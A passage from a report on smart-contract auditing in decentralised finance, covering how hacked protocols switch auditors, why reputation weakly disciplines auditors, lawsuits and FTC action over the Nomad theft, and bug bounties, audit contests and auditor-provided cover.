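The study measures what happened to the auditors' clients, not to the auditors' sales. A fall in deposits could lead clients to leave their auditor or demand lower fees, which would fit the temporary loss of market share that Landsman and colleagues found. But neither study tracks whether the protocols that lost deposits then changed auditors.

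### Where hacked protocols go next

Hacked protocols often change auditors, and they mostly choose bigger ones. In a sample of 1,179 larger protocols, Landsman and colleagues found that hacked protocols had about 1.8 times the odds of switching auditors or hiring one for the first time, after adjusting for other characteristics.

| Change of auditor | Odds after a hack, relative to no hack | Statistically significant? |
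|---|---|---|
| From no auditor to a leading firm | 4.9 times | Yes |
| From a lesser firm to a leading firm | 3.6 times | Yes |
| From one lesser firm to another | 1.6 times | Only at the 10% level |
| From a leading firm to a lesser firm | 1.3 times | No |
| From no auditor to a lesser firm | 0.5 times | No |

These are relative odds, so they don't show how many protocols switched. The margins of error are also wide. For protocols that had no auditor before the hack, the odds of hiring a leading firm could be from about 1.5 to 16 times as high. The sample leaves out most small protocols, many of which may close after a theft without hiring anyone.

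Still, it is fairly clear that a lesser firm risks losing a hacked client to a larger competitor, while there is no significant sign that hacked clients of leading firms move to lesser ones. So when a leading firm loses market share after a hack, it may be losing potential new clients more than existing ones. New clients are easier to lose because they have not yet spent weeks explaining their code to the auditor.

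Large hacks elsewhere in the market have a similar effect. After such hacks, new protocols with oracles became more likely to choose a leading audit firm and 5.0 percentage points less likely to choose a lesser one, relative to other protocols. These thefts therefore seem to move customers from small auditors to large ones, even if a large auditor had approved the hacked code.

Choosing a leading audit firm after a hack would be sensible if those firms were better at preventing hacks, but the evidence for that is weak. The choice could also be meant to reassure depositors. After a theft, a protocol's managers can defend hiring the best-known auditor more easily than hiring an obscure one, whichever firm does better work. Either motive protects the leading firms as a group, because customers who leave CertiK for PeckShield, or the reverse, are still hiring a leading firm whose clients have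 been robbed.

Some of the business goes to bug bounties rather than audit firms. Hacked protocols had about 2.8 times the odds of starting a bounty, and the increase was larger for those that had used a lesser auditor than for those with a leading one. These protocols were usually adding a bounty to an earlier audit, so the audit firm did not necessarily lose a sale.

### What happened to individual firms

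The firms' own histories show that an auditor can survive a large failure. We can't tell from them how much business the failure cost, because nobody knows how much the firm would have won without it.

CertiK is the clearest case of an audit firm keeping its business after thefts involving its clients. It reached its $2 billion valuation three months after the Arbix Finance theft, so its investors evidently expected growing demand to outweigh any damage to its reputation. A month after that, it was promoting new badges. CertiK has continued to sell audits and expand its security scores since the theft from Merlin's users in April 2023.

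In June 2024, the crypto exchange Kraken accused security researchers of using a flaw to withdraw almost $3 million and refusing to give it back. CertiK identified itself as the firm involved, said it had been testing Kraken's defences, and accused Kraken of threatening its employees. It returned the money. The dispute didn't cast doubt on CertiK's technical skill, since the flaw was real, but it raised the question of whether clients could trust the firm's judgement. The market-share study can't show whether CertiK lost customers as a result, because it tracks only hacks of audited protocols.

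Quantstamp also stayed in business after the August 2022 theft from Nomad. Three years later it was bidding for work from Venus, and Landsman and colleagues include it among the leading firms. Quantstamp had a good defence, because Nomad's live code was very different from the version it had reviewed. Customers may have accepted this defence, or they may never have looked into the matter.

OpenZeppelin's fortunes after the Balancer theft are a similarly weak test, because the firm had never reviewed the vulnerable pools. S&P Global agreed to buy it ten months after the attack, so the theft did not put off a large and cautious buyer. Trail of Bits and Certora are more interesting cases because they had reviewed the pools. Both published detailed descriptions of their work after the theft, which is roughly what Landsman and colleagues' account of CertiK suggests firms should do. Both still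 operate, but they could have lost substantial business, since private firms seldom publish their revenue or how many clients they have lost.

A breach can even make a protocol a better customer. OpenZeppelin was one of the firms that had audited Compound before it lost $80 million in September 2021, and Compound renewed its large contract with OpenZeppelin in 2025. A protocol that has just lost that much money has good reason to spend more on security, so OpenZeppelin could have benefited from the loss whether or not it was at fault.

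Euler gave new work to other auditors after the theft of March 2023. Zellic's *Assessment reports* shows work for Euler's developer from April 2023. Cantina, another auditor, later reviewed Euler's exchange and found nine minor issues, according to rekt.news' *Blockchain Security Brief*. Euler may have looked elsewhere because of its experience with its earlier auditors, although large protocols often hire several firms anyway. Cetus, a Zellic client, also suffered a theft in May 2025.

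## How strongly can reputation discipline an auditor whose clients pay?

Reputation probably gives most smart-contract auditors too little reason to be as careful as depositors would like. An auditor can lose some clients after a hack, but depositors usually lose far more, and it can take years to tell a careless auditor from an unlucky one. Reputation should work better for expensive specialists and for auditors of protocols whose investors read the reports.

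### Two audiences

An auditor has to satisfy both depositors and its client. Depositors want it to find every flaw a thief could use. The client may also want a quick job, a low price, a well-known name and a report that lists few problems.

These wishes are mostly compatible when founders keep their own money in the protocol or hope to run it for years, because they have a lot to lose and are better off hearing about a serious flaw before launch. The wishes conflict when founders plan to sell their tokens and leave within weeks, because those founders need the badge only until the sale. Founders who intend to steal the deposits, as Merlin's developers did, have reason to avoid a thorough audit.

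Bouvard and Levy (2013) model this conflict mathematically in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets*. In the model, a certifier tests products for sellers, who pay a fixed fee in advance. Good products always pass, and the certifier catches bad ones with a probability that depends partly on effort nobody else can see. It earns nothing extra for passing a bad product, so any temptation to be lenient comes from its wish to attract future customers.

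Sellers of good products prefer an accurate certifier, because buyers pay more for products it has approved. Sellers of bad products also benefit from its reputation, but only if they pass. If passing is worth $1 million and the fee is $50,000, they will apply as long as their chance of passing is above 5%. A certifier that becomes too accurate loses these customers. Its profit can therefore be highest when its reputation is middling, which gives a certifier with a better reputation a reason to become less careful. The later journal version, *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, presents this only as a possibility.

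The effect may be rare among smart-contract auditors, because audits are cheap compared with what they can bring in for clients. The $1 million in the example is close to the gain in value measured for the median audited project with a traded token. On those numbers, bad clients would keep applying until the auditor caught 95% of them.

However, the model assumes that buyers know how accurate each certifier is. A certifier known to be useless would have no customers, since its approval would be worth nothing. In practice, TechRate sold many audits while reporting hardly any issues, perhaps partly because depositors didn't know how auditors differed.

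*Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) describes a related problem among credit rating agencies, which are also paid by the companies they rate. An agency can build a "double reputation", for credibility among investors and, privately, for leniency among its clients. The danger is greatest in markets with few clients, who keep coming back and remember how the agency treated them. Most protocols aren't repeat clients, since the archive holds only about 1.2 reports per protocol. But large protocols that need regular reviews are, and so are launch platforms that send one project after another to the same partner auditors.

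### What a hack costs the auditor

By a rough calculation, a hack costs the auditor far less than it costs depositors. Suppose protocols buy 250 audits a quarter at $50,000 each. Suppose also that the victim's auditor loses 4.2 percentage points of market share, the three-month estimate from the previous section, for one quarter. The auditor then loses 10.5 audits, or $525,000 in fees. The average breach in Landsman and colleagues' data cost more than $20 million, about 38 times as much.

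Now suppose the auditor could spend another $20,000 on each review. The extra work pays for itself if it prevents at least $20,000 of expected losses:

reduction in risk needed = cost of the extra review ÷ loss from a breach

The extra $20,000 review breaks even for the auditor if it cuts the risk by about 3.8 percentage points ($20,000 ÷ $525,000). The benefit to depositors matches that cost at a cut of only 0.1 points ($20,000 ÷ $20 million). If the review cut the risk by one point, depositors would gain ten times what it cost, but the auditor would lose money on it.

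About 4% of protocols were hacked within six months of launch, so the auditor would break even only if the extra work prevented nearly all hacks. Even a perfect code review could not do that, because about 32% of the thefts in Beyer's data had causes outside the protocol's own code. If the same share applied here, perfect code would reduce the risk by about 2.7 percentage points.

The size of the market and the fee are assumptions, and the loss of market share is uncertain. Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

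| Change to the example | Auditor's loss from a hack | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $525,000 | 3.8 points |
| 500 audits a quarter | $1.05 million | 1.9 points |
| The lost share takes a year to recover | $2.1 million | 1.0 point |
| Loss of 8.1 points of share (high end of the 95% range) | $1.01 million | 2.0 points |
| Loss of 0.3 points of share (low end) | $37,500 | 53 points |
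| Only 40% of the lost fees would have been profit | $210,000 | 9.5 points |

The second row may be closer to the true number of audits, because Landsman and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 reports over five years, or about 500 a quarter. But many audits cost far less than $50,000. Even in the most favourable row, the extra review would have to prevent about one in four hacks to pay for itself.

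Most importantly, the example leaves out that clients may be willing to pay for more care. A founder who would personally lose $2 million in a hack gains from the extra review if it cuts the risk by one percentage point, and can pay the auditor to do it. The auditor then doesn't need its reputation to cover the cost, although the client still can't easily tell how carefully the auditor uses the extra time. The example also leaves out lawsuits, professional pride and the discounts that other clients might demand after a hack.

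Extra care isn't always worth the money for depositors either. If a protocol holds only $500,000, depositors can't lose more than that, so a $20,000 review would have to cut the risk of a total loss by at least four percentage points to be worth its price.

### How long it takes to spot a careless auditor

Reputation can reward good work only if customers can recognise it. Suppose that thieves rob 4% of one firm's clients and 2% of another's. The usual formula gives the number of clients each firm would need before a statistical test could reliably tell the two apart:

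clients per firm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Few audit firms have close to 1,140 clients. In the DeFiYield archive, only TechRate had written that many reports. In Landsman and colleagues' sample, which covers five years, all the leading firms together were hired before launch by about 945 of the 4,108 protocols (23%). A firm with a fifth of the market in the example above would need almost six years to review 1,140 protocols, and by then many of its auditors might have left.

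Very bad firms are easier to identify. Distinguishing an 8% failure rate from a 2% one takes only about 200 clients per firm. Even without proof to a scientific standard, a firm's record can give a protocol's team a useful hint when choosing an auditor. If the 4% firm and the 2% firm have 100 clients each, the 2% firm will have had fewer hacks about 73% of the time.

All of these figures depend on the two firms' clients being equally risky. A careful firm that specialises in complicated lending protocols may have more hacked clients than a careless one that reviews simple tokens, so a direct comparison could favour the careless firm.

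### Several auditors, one hack

Large protocols often hire several auditors, so customers must decide which to blame for a hack. If they divided the blame equally among four firms, each firm in the example would lose about $131,000, and the extra review would have to cut the risk by 15 percentage points to pay for itself. The market-share estimates don't show whether customers divide blame this way, but each firm can blame the others.

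Disputes over scope make blame even harder to assign. After the Euler theft, a customer who wanted to know which auditors were at fault would have had to compare the files and code versions that six firms had reviewed.

Bouvard and Levy find that using several certifiers can weaken the incentive to be careful, even if everybody knows who made each mistake. When a seller can hire only one certifier, good sellers choose the more accurate one, so competition encourages accuracy. When sellers can cheaply hire two, they hire both, and the certifiers no longer compete for customers. Sellers of bad products must then pass two tests, which discourages them from applying, and each certifier can win some of them back by being less accurate than it would have been alone. A second audit may still find flaws that the first missed, but both firms may put in less effort than a protocol's developers would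 expect from two separate reviews.

### The privacy seal that attracted worse websites

Website privacy seals show how a certificate can stay popular without indicating quality. TRUSTe charged websites to display its seal, and its customers included Microsoft and eBay. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. BBBOnLine, a competing scheme, had stricter rules for its seal.

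| Websites | Number tested | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common among untrustworthy sites (0.38%) than trustworthy ones (0.17%). The difference remained statistically significant after Edelman adjusted for the sites' popularity and type. It also remained when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

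Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. When an early version of his findings came out, TRUSTe (2006) rejected them, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. That doesn't contradict Edelman's result, because a certifier can turn away some bad applicants and still attract a group that is worse than average.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not cover, such as how much email a site sent. But Edelman argues that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. Smart-contract badges have the same problem when depositors assume an audit covered more than it did.

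If users had learned that the seal meant little, websites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some users learned slowly and others trusted seals without question. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later members could profit from the good name those companies had given the seal. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. (Edelman judged the early sites by their later behaviour, because no older test results were available.)

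BBBOnLine's privacy seal was stricter, but it did not win the market. Sites that held it seemed slightly better than average, though there were too few to rule out chance. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals, had a backlog of applications, and later stopped accepting new ones.

Smart-contract audits should do better than TRUSTe's seal in some respects. Risky protocols often buy audits for a good reason, which is that their code is complicated. A theft is also much easier to notice than a gradual increase in junk mail, so depositors should learn faster which certificates to distrust.

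### Where reputation works better

An auditor with a few valuable clients has more to lose from a hack. OpenZeppelin's 2023 offer to Venus was worth $554,400, so losing one client of that size would cost an auditor more than the total loss in the example. If a hack meant losing a contract like Compound's, at $4 million a year, $20,000 of extra work would pay for itself if it cut the risk of a hack by half a percentage point. But an auditor may be reluctant to upset such a valuable client, which is the danger Frenkel describes.

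Expensive firms can also afford to refuse clients whose code or founders they distrust, and honest founders may pay more for an auditor known to do this.

Individual auditors' reputations could help too. An auditor who signs a report takes that record to the next job, even if the firm closes or changes its name. Few audit reports name the person who approved them, but the firms Boxmining rated highest were about ten times as likely as the others to name that person. Landsman and colleagues contrast audit firms, whose reputations spread by word of mouth, with bounty hunters, whose records are in public repositories.

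Large investors can pay engineers to read audit reports and can refuse to fund a protocol that has hired a poor auditor. Protocols that relied more on outside funding were more likely to choose a leading audit firm. However, only 5% of the protocols in the sample had raised outside money before launch, so most had no such investor when they chose their auditor.

Depositors also seem to give some weight to auditors' records, since Knechel and colleagues found that they withdrew money from an auditor's other clients after one client was hacked. But those withdrawals came within about a week, when few depositors could have known whether the auditor was at fault, so careful auditors may suffer almost as much as careless ones.

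## Can the law hold an auditor or its client to account?

The law has so far put little pressure on smart-contract auditors. Depositors have no contract with the auditor, so they can't easily sue over a missed flaw, and none seems to have won damages from an auditor in a reported case. The auditor's client is easier to hold to account, as the US government's case against the company behind Nomad shows. Some regulators have rules about audits, but these mostly apply to licensed companies and token issuers, and many DeFi protocols fall outside them.

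### Can depositors sue the auditor?

About 71% of the reports in the DeFiYield archive include a legal disclaimer. These typically state that the report does not endorse the project or guarantee that the code is free of flaws. Audits of company accounts also have disclaimers, so including one is not a sign of careless work.

Even without a disclaimer, a depositor's claim against an auditor would be weak, as a lawsuit over the Nomad theft illustrates. The original complaint, *Singh v. Illusory Systems, Inc. et al* (2023), names as defendants Nomad's developer, the companies that held the keys to the bridge, and investors such as Coinbase. It makes no claim against Quantstamp or any other auditor. Mannu Singh, a crypto investor, had lost about $172,000, and Iagon, a data-storage company that joined the case later, had lost about $4.2 million.

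A judge threw out their negligence claims in March 2024. The ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Singh v. Illusory Systems Inc. Memorandum Order* (2024), applies Utah's economic loss rule, which restricts negligence claims over purely financial losses. The rule works differently depending on whether the two sides have a contract:

- If a contract covers the matter, the contract decides who bears the loss, unless the defendant also had a separate legal duty. Singh had accepted Nomad's terms of use. Iagon had accepted a software licence that provided the code "AS IS" and made Iagon "solely responsible" for deciding whether to use it.
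- If there is no contract, the victim can recover financial losses only if the negligence also injured somebody or damaged other property. The judge gave this as an alternative reason for dismissing the claims against the outside key-holders.

Auditors have no contract with depositors either, and unlike those key-holders, they never control the depositors' money.

The victims argued that the defendants had a separate duty to keep users' money safe. The judge replied that Utah courts have recognised such a duty between parties with no direct relationship only if the defendant was a fiduciary (someone legally bound to act in another's interest) or had an obligation to deal fairly under a statute or licence. Code auditors need no licence, so a depositor would have trouble showing that an auditor owed them this duty. Licensing auditors could make them easier to sue, as well as keeping out incompetent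 firms.

This was one judge's reading of one state's law, and it did not concern an auditor. The judge noted that neither victim claimed to be unsophisticated. An ordinary depositor who relied on an expert's report might have a stronger case, and courts elsewhere may be more sympathetic.

#### Fraud

The economic loss rule did not stop Iagon from suing Nomad's developer for fraud. By Iagon's account, its chief executive asked Nomad in April 2022 whether the bridge was "thoroughly tested", and a Nomad employee said yes. The employee added that the bridge had been audited in October 2021 and that Quantstamp was working on another audit. Iagon moved 500 million of its own tokens over the bridge that day, about three weeks before Nomad expected Quantstamp's report.

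The judge allowed the fraud claim to proceed because of the employee's other answers. The employee had said that software called Watchers would block fraudulent transactions, but Iagon says Nomad had not yet put it in place. He had also said that nobody owned the tokens in the bridge, although the key-holders could control them. The judge decided only that Iagon had alleged enough to continue, not whether either statement was fraudulent.

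The answer about audits is closer to how projects use badges, and it is harder to challenge as fraud. Under Utah law, fraud requires a false statement about an existing fact, made recklessly or with knowledge that it was false. "We have been audited" can be true and still give a customer far too much confidence.

#### Other lawsuits

After a hack of bZx, a lending protocol, 14 users also sued for negligence, according to Skadden's *Putative Class Action Lawsuit Alleges DAO Members Are Jointly and Severally Liable* (2022). The defendants included the protocol's DAO, its two founders and two companies that had invested in it. The users' losses ranged from $800 to $450,000. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $800, so small depositors depend on group lawsuits, in which plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has money and can be found.

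A client, or whoever takes over its claims in bankruptcy, may have a better case against an outside expert because the client and the expert worked together directly. The representative of Celsius, a bankrupt crypto lender, is suing Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company. The Rage's *Chainalysis Sued For Deception In Celsius Scam* reports 16 claims, including false advertising and helping Celsius's managers breach their duties. The complaint alleges that Chainalysis used its relationship with Celsius to gain credibility and win customers.

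In May 2025 Chainalysis asked a judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Celsius was trying to shift the blame for its own executives' fraud, according to Law360's *Celsius Network LLC et al v. Chainalysis, Inc* (2025). Chainalysis was not acting as a code auditor, but an auditor could make the same argument if a project like Merlin sued it after the project's own developers had stolen the deposits.

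### Can the authorities punish misleading claims?

Government agencies can act without showing that a particular customer relied on a particular lie. The FTC's two-count complaint against Illusory Systems, Nomad's developer, alleges that the company's poor security practices were unfair to consumers and that it misled them, "expressly or by implication", about how securely it developed its software.

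The FTC contrasts Nomad's advertising with what its managers wrote in private. The company advertised "high security, low cost, and fast bridging". The chief executive privately described the product as a free interface to a protocol that "may have bugs / issues". The chief operating officer agreed with refusing one user a refund on the ground that "there are no guarantees of safety". Months before the theft, an engineer had warned the chief executive that the rush to release code was preventing proper testing.

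None of the advertisements quoted in the complaint mentions an audit, and the FTC neither names nor charges an auditor. The complaint mentions audits only because Nomad wrote the vulnerable code in response to one. The case is a precedent for punishing exaggerated security claims in general, and offers little guidance on badges. But the same reasoning could apply to a badge that is literally true. A project that displays an auditor's logo after rewriting most of the code implies that someone has checked the code its customers are using.

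The FTC can also act against the certifier. In 2014 TRUSTe, the privacy-seal company, agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. Proving that a certifier skipped a check is much easier than proving that it did one carelessly.

#### The settlement

Illusory agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC (2025) accepted the settlement subject to final approval and gave the public until 20 January 2026 to comment. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* would ban Illusory from misrepresenting how securely it develops software or protects customers' assets. If Illusory operates a bridge, it would also have to test its code properly, monitor for suspicious activity and be able to pause the system quickly, unless a pause is technically impossible.

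The penalties are light compared with the losses. Illusory would have to return whatever it hasn't already returned of the roughly $37.5 million in assets it recovered, but users lost more than $100 million beyond that amount. Once the order is final, each violation could cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC. The order would last ten years, which is half the FTC's usual term according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10 Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education*.

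### Does any law require an audit?

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since December 2024, requires token issuers to report the outcome of any technology audit in their white paper, the disclosure document for buyers. It does not require them to have their code audited. Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, cites its auditors in its EU white paper.

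That statement differs from a logo on a website because an issuer can be liable to token holders for misleading information in the white paper, which gives it a reason to describe the audit accurately. But the liability falls on the issuer, and MiCA does not license code auditors. MiCA also excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary, although whether a particular protocol qualifies is often debatable.

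Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority requires the crypto companies it licenses to hire independent outsiders to test their systems, including any smart contracts they use. This is an exception, since the client usually decides whether to have an audit. The requirement does little to protect depositors in a protocol run by anonymous developers who never applied for a licence.

If every licensed company must have an audit, the badge shows depositors only that the company has met the minimum, and the quality of the audit matters more. A mandate without standards could help the cheapest auditors, because some clients would want only the certificate.

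The Nomad settlement is much more specific about what a required review must involve:

| | Typical smart-contract audit | Assessment under the Nomad order |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The client | Illusory, but an FTC official can refuse its choice |
| What the review covers | Files that the client and auditor agree on | The whole security programme, with access to all relevant systems and code so that the assessor can set the scope |
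| When it happens | When the client wants one | After the first year, then every two years |
| Evidence | Each firm's own method | Findings may not rely mainly on what managers say |
| Who signs | Usually the firm | The assessor, who must list the hours each team member worked |
| Who gets the report | The client, which often decides whether to publish it | The FTC gets the first report automatically and later ones on request |

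The client still hires the assessor, so the conflict of interest remains. But an assessor who wants more of this work also has to satisfy the FTC, which has no reason to prefer a flattering report. The assessor must keep the underlying documents for five years and hand them over on request, so the FTC could check later whether the work was careless.

The order does not require Illusory to publish the assessments, so they would be of little direct use to depositors. The order also came more than three years after the theft. Similar conditions would protect depositors better if they applied before a project took deposits, though small projects might not be able to afford them.

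### Should auditors be liable as gatekeepers?

Legal scholars use "gatekeeper" to mean someone who can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. The usual examples in company law are accountants who certify financial statements. Making gatekeepers liable gives them a reason to refuse.

Villanueva Collao's *Cryptogatekeepers as a Response to Conflicts of Interest in Decentralized Finance* applies this idea to crypto. Most DeFi projects have no board to restrain the founders. Founders who cheat investors can also return under another pseudonym, which weakens the deterrent effect of both legal penalties and a bad reputation. The paper proposes a public registry of crypto intermediaries, licences that countries would mutually recognise, and standard reporting of audit results.

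Auditors are attractive candidates for this role. They are usually real companies with an address and a business to protect, and they have seen the code, as CertiK had before the theft at Merlin.

However, a gatekeeper is useful only if wrongdoers can't bypass it. A project that a careful auditor refuses can hire a cheaper one, or launch without an audit. Liability would therefore work better if the law also required projects to get an audit from a licensed firm, but that requirement would be hard to enforce against anonymous developers.

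The other main objection is that liability would make audits too expensive or drive careful firms out of the market. The example from the previous section, with its $50,000 audit and $20 million average breach, gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose, as in the earlier data, that thieves rob 4% of clients and that the cause is within the audit's scope in 20 of 68 cases. If the auditor had to pay for every such hack, the expected cost per audit would be:

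4% × (20 ÷ 68) × the amount it must pay

The last column below shows how much an extra $20,000 of review would have to reduce the risk of a hack to pay for itself. It counts both the payment and the $525,000 in fees that the auditor was assumed to lose after a hack.

| Most the auditor must pay | Expected cost per audit | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 3.8 points |
| $500,000 | $5,900 | 2.0 points |
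| $3 million | $35,000 | 0.6 points |
| $20 million | $235,000 | 0.1 points |

Limiting the auditor's liability to $500,000 would be affordable but achieve little. On these figures, flaws within an audit's scope account for only about 1.2 percentage points of the risk of a hack, so even an extra review that caught all of them would not pay for itself. A $3 million limit would make the extra review worthwhile if it prevented about half of the hacks caused by these flaws, but the auditor might have to raise its price by 70% to cover expected payments. With unlimited liability, expected payments would be almost five times the fee.

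These figures overstate the cost in one respect, because a negligence rule would make the auditor pay only if it had been careless. But they leave out legal fees, and after a theft, when the flaw looks obvious, judges might find it hard to tell carelessness from bad luck. A careful firm with assets would also be a better target for a lawsuit than a careless one without them, so the careful firm might be the first to leave the market. Firms that stayed could protect themselves by agreeing to review less of the code.

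Liability for misleading publicity would avoid many of these problems. An auditor can't promise to find every flaw, but it can easily make sure that a badge links to the report and gives the date, the code version and any serious problems still open. It could also withdraw the badge when it learns that the client has replaced the code. Such liability would make it riskier for auditors and their clients to profit from an audit that depositors misunderstand, though it wouldn't make auditors search harder for flaws.

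## What has the industry tried besides reputation?

The crypto industry has tried paying researchers for each flaw they find (bug bounties), making auditors share losses, checking more than the code, and using AI to review code more cheaply. Bug bounties have the best evidence, though it is weak. Auditors who promised compensation have covered only a small part of what depositors lost.

### Bug bounties

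A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. A researcher who finds no flaw earns nothing, whereas an auditor on a fixed fee is paid either way. Bounties also continue after launch, so they can cover later changes to the code.

Most bounties pay according to severity. Sherlock's own bounty, on the platform Immunefi, pays at least $50,000 for a critical flaw but no more than 10% of the damage the flaw could cause. The rules may also exclude problems that an earlier audit report mentioned. This stops researchers from copying old reports, but a client who ignored an auditor's warning may then owe nothing to the person who later proves how dangerous the problem is.

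Immunefi had paid out more than $100 million for over 3,000 bug reports by June 2024, according to The Block's *Web3 bug bounty platform Immunefi surpasses $100 million in ethical hacker payouts* (2024). That is about $33,000 a report. Since an average breach costs more than $20 million, the payments would be worthwhile if one report in 600 prevented such a breach.

Landsman and colleagues found that only 4% of protocols had a bug bounty before launch, so they tracked protocols month by month after launch. Those with a bounty were about 0.4 percentage points less likely to be hacked, and their losses were roughly 11% smaller. Both differences were statistically significant.

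The comparison may make bounties look more effective than they are. A team needs money and staff to run one, and such a team may be more careful in other ways. A protocol that starts a bounty in its second year has also already survived its first few months, when most hacks happen, and the controls listed in the draft don't include a protocol's age. On the other hand, many protocols start a bounty because they have just lost money to a hack, which could make bounties look less effective than they are.

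To get around these problems, the researchers again used the release of ChatGPT as an instrument. After the release, protocols with a public code repository became 2.4 percentage points more likely to have a bounty, relative to other protocols. The researchers concluded that bounties reduced hacks and losses.

However, if ChatGPT led the same protocols to drop their leading auditors and start bounties, neither this test nor the earlier one can separate the two effects. The results are also hard to reconcile, since the estimates for leading auditors imply that hacks became more common among protocols with a repository, while those for bounties imply that hacks became less common. Both could be true because the samples differ, but they can't both be simple evidence of how ChatGPT affected security.

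The estimated effect is also too large to be credible. The method the draft describes implies that a bounty would cut the chance of a hack by about 28 percentage points, but thieves hacked only about 4% of protocols within six months of launch. The low cost of each report is a better argument for bounties than this estimate.

A bug bounty can't match what a thief can steal. Euler had announced a $1 million bounty programme before an attacker took $197 million from it in March 2023. Sherlock said afterwards that it had been offering $500,000 for a flaw of that kind. Bounties work when someone who would rather be paid legally finds the flaw before a thief does.

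### Audit contests

In an audit contest, many researchers review the same fixed version of the code for a limited time and compete for a prize pool. Judges then decide which reports are valid, rate their severity and group those that describe the same flaw. Sherlock recommends contests for breadth and an ordinary audit for a deeper look at a system's design.

The contest platform Code4rena made most of the prize money conditional on someone finding a serious flaw. Under the standard terms described by its owner, Zellic, if nobody found a flaw of high or medium severity, the client got back 96% of the prize pool and paid a separate fee for the judging.

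These terms move the financial risk from the client to the researchers, who may work for weeks and earn almost nothing. They also put pressure on the judges, whose decision is worth $96,000 to the client if the only finding is on the border between low and medium severity. A fixed judging fee helps, but the platform still wants the client to come back.

Large prizes attract talented people. The blockchain project zkSync put $1.1 million into one Code4rena contest, and a single researcher won more than $500,000 of it, according to Runtime Verification (2024). But contestants choose which files to read and focus on those where they expect to win, so dull code that a previous auditor has already checked may get little attention.

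Sherlock tried to fix this by guaranteeing one lead auditor high pay and letting other auditors compete for a shared prize pool. The best competitors could later become lead auditors, which tied their careers to what they found. Sherlock first used this model for Sentiment, a protocol that a hacker later exploited.

After the theft, Euler used almost every available measure. It spent $4 million on security for its second version and published 29 audit reports, according to Cointelegraph's *Euler announces 29 audit reports after $4M spent to shore up security*. Researchers in a $1.25 million contest then found no flaw of medium severity or worse. That is reassuring because the prize gave them a good reason to look, but few protocols can spend so much.

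There is little evidence on whether contests prevent more thefts than ordinary audits. Landsman and colleagues list Code4rena as a marketplace for bounty hunters, so their results for bounties may include some contests.

The business has also been shrinking. Zellic bought Code4rena in August 2024 (The Block, *Zellic acquires Paradigm-backed smart contract audit platform Code4rena*, 2024) and later waived its platform fees "indefinitely". On 13 May 2026 Code4rena announced that it would close, and Immunefi took over its bounty customers (ThreatCluster, *Immunefi Takes Over Code4rena's Bug Bounty Clients Amid Shutdown*).

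Sherlock's site listed 298 contests in April 2026. Two were active, including one for the XRP Ledger blockchain with $550,000 in prizes. The web addresses of Sherlock's documentation now label contests as deprecated and replaced by Audit Engine, its AI-based service, but the company was still advertising contests in August.

### Auditors who bear losses

An auditor that pays for the flaws it misses has a direct reason to look harder. Sherlock took this idea further than most. It audited Euler's contracts before launch and provided cover from the first day, in what Euler called a $10 million collaboration. It later reviewed the upgrade that contained the fatal flaw.

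The day after the theft, Sherlock agreed to a $4.5 million claim and had already paid $3.3 million of it, according to The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023). The article called this the first time an auditor had "paid back millions of dollars for a missed vulnerability". The claim was 2.3% of Euler's loss. Euler's cover was nominally up to $7 million, but another limit tied the payment to the size of the pool that funded it.

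That pool belonged mostly to outside investors, known as stakers, who deposited dollar tokens and earned interest in return for bearing the risk. Nexus Mutual, a crypto mutual that sells cover against hacks, had agreed to share the cost. Its *Euler Finance Exploit* records that it paid Sherlock $1 million, a quarter of what remained of the claim after a $500,000 deductible. The stakers therefore bore up to $3.5 million.

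The people who missed the flaw did not bear most of the loss, which weakens the incentive the scheme was supposed to create. Stakers had to trust the audits much as Euler's depositors did, and one told DL News that Sherlock "downplays the risks to depositors" (*DeFi insurer Sherlock teeters on the edge after reserves fall 90%*). Sherlock still suffered, because it needed new stakers to stay in business, and its co-founder Jack Sanford called payouts like Euler's "an existential risk".

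The payment did settle who pays for a missed flaw, because a contract for cover decides that in advance, without waiting for audit firms to agree on whose fault it was. Firms usually argue about this. Rekt News' *After the Post-Mortem* describes how, after Cork Protocol lost $12 million in May 2025, Sanford publicly asked why two competitors, Cantina and Spearbit, had failed to prevent the loss.

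#### Why cover has stayed small

Sherlock charged about 3% of the covered amount a year, so $2 million of cover cost $60,000. That price makes sense only if each client has a valid claim about once every 33 years. After the thefts from Euler and Sentiment, Sanford admitted that claims were more frequent than Sherlock had expected.

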